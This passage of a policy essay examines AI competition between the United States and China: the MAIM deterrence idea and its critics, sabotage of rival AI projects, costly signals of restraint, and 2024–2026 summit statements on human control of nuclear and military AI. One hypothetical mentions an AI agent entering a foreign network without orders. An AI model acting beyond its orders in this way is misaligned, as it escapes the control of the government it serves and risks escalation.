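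The threatened state must also detect the project in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on spying and the size of the data centres that train the largest models to reveal it. Their main warning sign is the point at which AI systems begin to improve AI with little human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this threshold is too vague and comes too late. Satellite images would not show AI's share of a laboratory's research rising from 40 to 60 per cent in a month. If progress then becomes very fast, the rival may have only weeks to notice and act. Abecassis proposes an earlier threshold that monitors can check.

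Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* supports the objection with historical examples. Within weeks of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, aircraft carrying filter papers collected radioactive traces of it, but an advance in software leaves no such traces. The Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and DeepSeek's cheap, capable models both surprised American observers, although neither project was a complete secret.

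The argument next assumes that sabotage works. The methods range from bribing an insider to corrupt a training run, through cyber attacks on power and cooling, to missile strikes on data centres. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that these would stop a determined state for long. The state could keep copies of its models, spread its computers over many sites and protect them better after the first attack. Suppose each successful operation delays a project by six months and carries a 20 per cent risk that the victim identifies the attacker. A three-year delay would take six operations, and the attacker would have only a 26 per cent chance of avoiding identification in all six.

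In the last step, the builder gives in, but it could instead harden its data centres and threaten to retaliate for any attack on them. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, to make a strike on a data centre less likely to start a wider war. These measures would help, but remote sites and inspections would also make the data centres easier to attack, and a state that expected to win the race would have little reason to accept any of these measures.

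RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made a more basic criticism in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), arguing that MAIM works in the opposite way to mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. A nuclear power can wait if its forces would survive a first strike, because it could still retaliate. A state that waits under MAIM loses its ability to threaten its rival, whose AI may soon be too strong to stop. MAIM therefore relies on preventive attack and recreates the pressure to act early that survivable nuclear forces remove.

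Another RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), treats preventive attacks as possible only if leaders believe both that a rival's AI poses a grave threat and that attacking it would work without unacceptable consequences. Uncertainty about AI makes both beliefs harder to hold with confidence.

A state would consider sabotage if it expected a rival to dominate it, as MAIM assumes, but MAIM is less convincing as a plan for stability. Critics who doubt that the threat of sabotage would make the rival stop have the stronger argument.

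### Leads that have no visible threshold

A lead in one domain is less frightening than superintelligence and harder to police. Suppose a nuclear war would do a state 100 units of harm, a rival's general dominance in AI would do 50, and a rival's lead in one military task would do 8. Attacking the rival's project would halve the expected harm from its lead, a reduction of 25 units for general dominance and 4 for the single task. Covert sabotage carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, or 1 unit of expected harm, and an open strike carries a 10 per cent risk, or 10 units. On these figures, either kind of attack would be worthwhile against general dominance, but only sabotage would be worthwhile against a lead in the single task.

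| What the state expects | Loss avoided by attacking | Covert sabotage | Open strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dominance, 30% likely | 7.5 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| General dominance, 60% likely | 15 | Worth it | Worth it |
| Lead in one task, 30% likely | 1.2 | Worth it | Not worth it |
| Lead in one task, certain | 4 | Worth it | Not worth it |

With these invented numbers, suspicion of a narrow lead would be enough to justify covert sabotage, but even certainty would not justify an open strike. An exception would be a lead in a task that exposed the state's entire nuclear force, since losing that force could do as much harm as a rival's general dominance. Otherwise, the more likely result is a series of small, secret attacks. Each might seem to carry little risk for the attacker, but the risks add up, and an operation against a military network could reach a nuclear command system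 by accident.

Rivals may also have no target to sabotage when a capability is narrow. For example, engineers could use fairly ordinary computers to adapt an existing model to recognise missile launchers. The data centre they used might also serve hospitals and banks. The model's accuracy would improve gradually, and a rival could not observe the improvement from outside.

Cyber operations come closest to having a public threshold, because OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level. There is no public sign that any state tried to sabotage the model, and Xi visited Washington later that month. This one case proves little, since sabotage may have been covert and OpenAI sold access to the model commercially, but it does count against the idea that crossing a recognised threshold automatically provokes an attack.

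Since new hardware is harder to hide than better software, a state worried about its missiles would learn more from counting satellites, underwater drones and interceptors than from watching data centres. Because this hardware can be counted, negotiators could also agree to limit it.

### Making restraint believable

A state that does not plan to exploit its lead has to convince a rival of this, even though the rival expects it to lie. Schelling's requirement that a deterring state reassure its adversary applies here. Promises reveal little because an aggressor can easily make them too. A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile plans would find burdensome or would be unwilling to take. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies this idea to AI. Its examples of what a state could lose include money it cannot recover and, if it breaks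 a public commitment, its reputation through embarrassment.

Suppose China sees a 20 per cent chance that the United States is planning to exploit a lead in AI for a first strike. China thinks the United States would promise restraint 95 per cent of the time if it had no such plan and 90 per cent of the time if it did, so a promise would lower the estimate only to 19 per cent. Cancelling a network of submarine-hunting drones would reassure China more, because an attacker would need the drones. If China thinks the United States would cancel them 60 per cent of the time without a plan and 10 per cent with one, cancellation would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 4 per cent.

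Verification could make weaker promises more valuable, but software is very hard to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles, but they could miss a copy of a model, which a state can make in minutes and keep elsewhere. To prove that its classifier could not find Chinese launchers, the United States would have to show China how the classifier performed. China would learn which hiding methods worked and might abandon the others, so the United States would lose intelligence as well as secrecy. The proof would also not cover next year's version of the classifier.

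Human control is just as difficult to verify. After an inspector watches an officer approve a launch in an exercise, the state could switch to automatic approval the same day. Inspectors would probably do better to check things that take time to change, such as whether crews store warheads away from missiles. Separate storage would also allow more time for every launch decision, whether or not AI informed it.

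Hotlines require less trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow messages had hampered them during the Cuban missile crisis. A government could use a similar line to explain that an AI agent had entered a foreign network without orders. The explanation would be easier to believe if the government also supplied the agent's records and shut it down. A hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if the other side answered, a hotline would be of little use if leaders had only 90 seconds to decide.

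### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports that they also stressed that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the position, so each government can quote the other's words back to it.

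According to the Times, no official talks have followed on what the commitment means in practice. The commitment also does not cover the advice a leader receives. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the newspaper that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch.

Trump and Xi agreed on a broader set of talks in Washington in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a channel for reporting incidents and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits. The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. China's foreign ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and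 that a leader in AI should not open its work to others.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could reduce accidents, which both countries want to avoid. It would not reassure China about its missiles, because a model that passes every safety test may still be excellent at locating missiles.

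Reports conflict about what Trump and Xi agreed about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Several outlets then reported an agreement between the two countries, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it.

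| Account of the Shenzhen meetings | What it contains about AI |
|---|---|
| Declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin, 19 November | Nothing |
| Chinese summary of the Trump-Xi meeting, 19 November | Xi's call for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military use |
| Bessent's interview, 20 November | An agreement on human involvement in military decisions |
| Trump's press conference, 20 November | A suggestion that the two countries could establish safeguards together |

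The Chinese summary, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reproduces in part, is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, Xi had already used almost the same phrase at the White House in September. The public record does not show whether Bessent accurately described a private exchange or read a specific promise into a general remark.

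His own wording also varied, from "any military decisions" at first to "major" military actions later. The second version is much narrower and would allow a drone to choose and attack a tank without human approval. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

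In their three-power declaration, Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Trump and Xi separately agreed to draw up an action plan for what the Chinese side calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but neither has published details. The 2024 statement remains the firmer commitment on AI and nuclear launch because both governments put it in writing.
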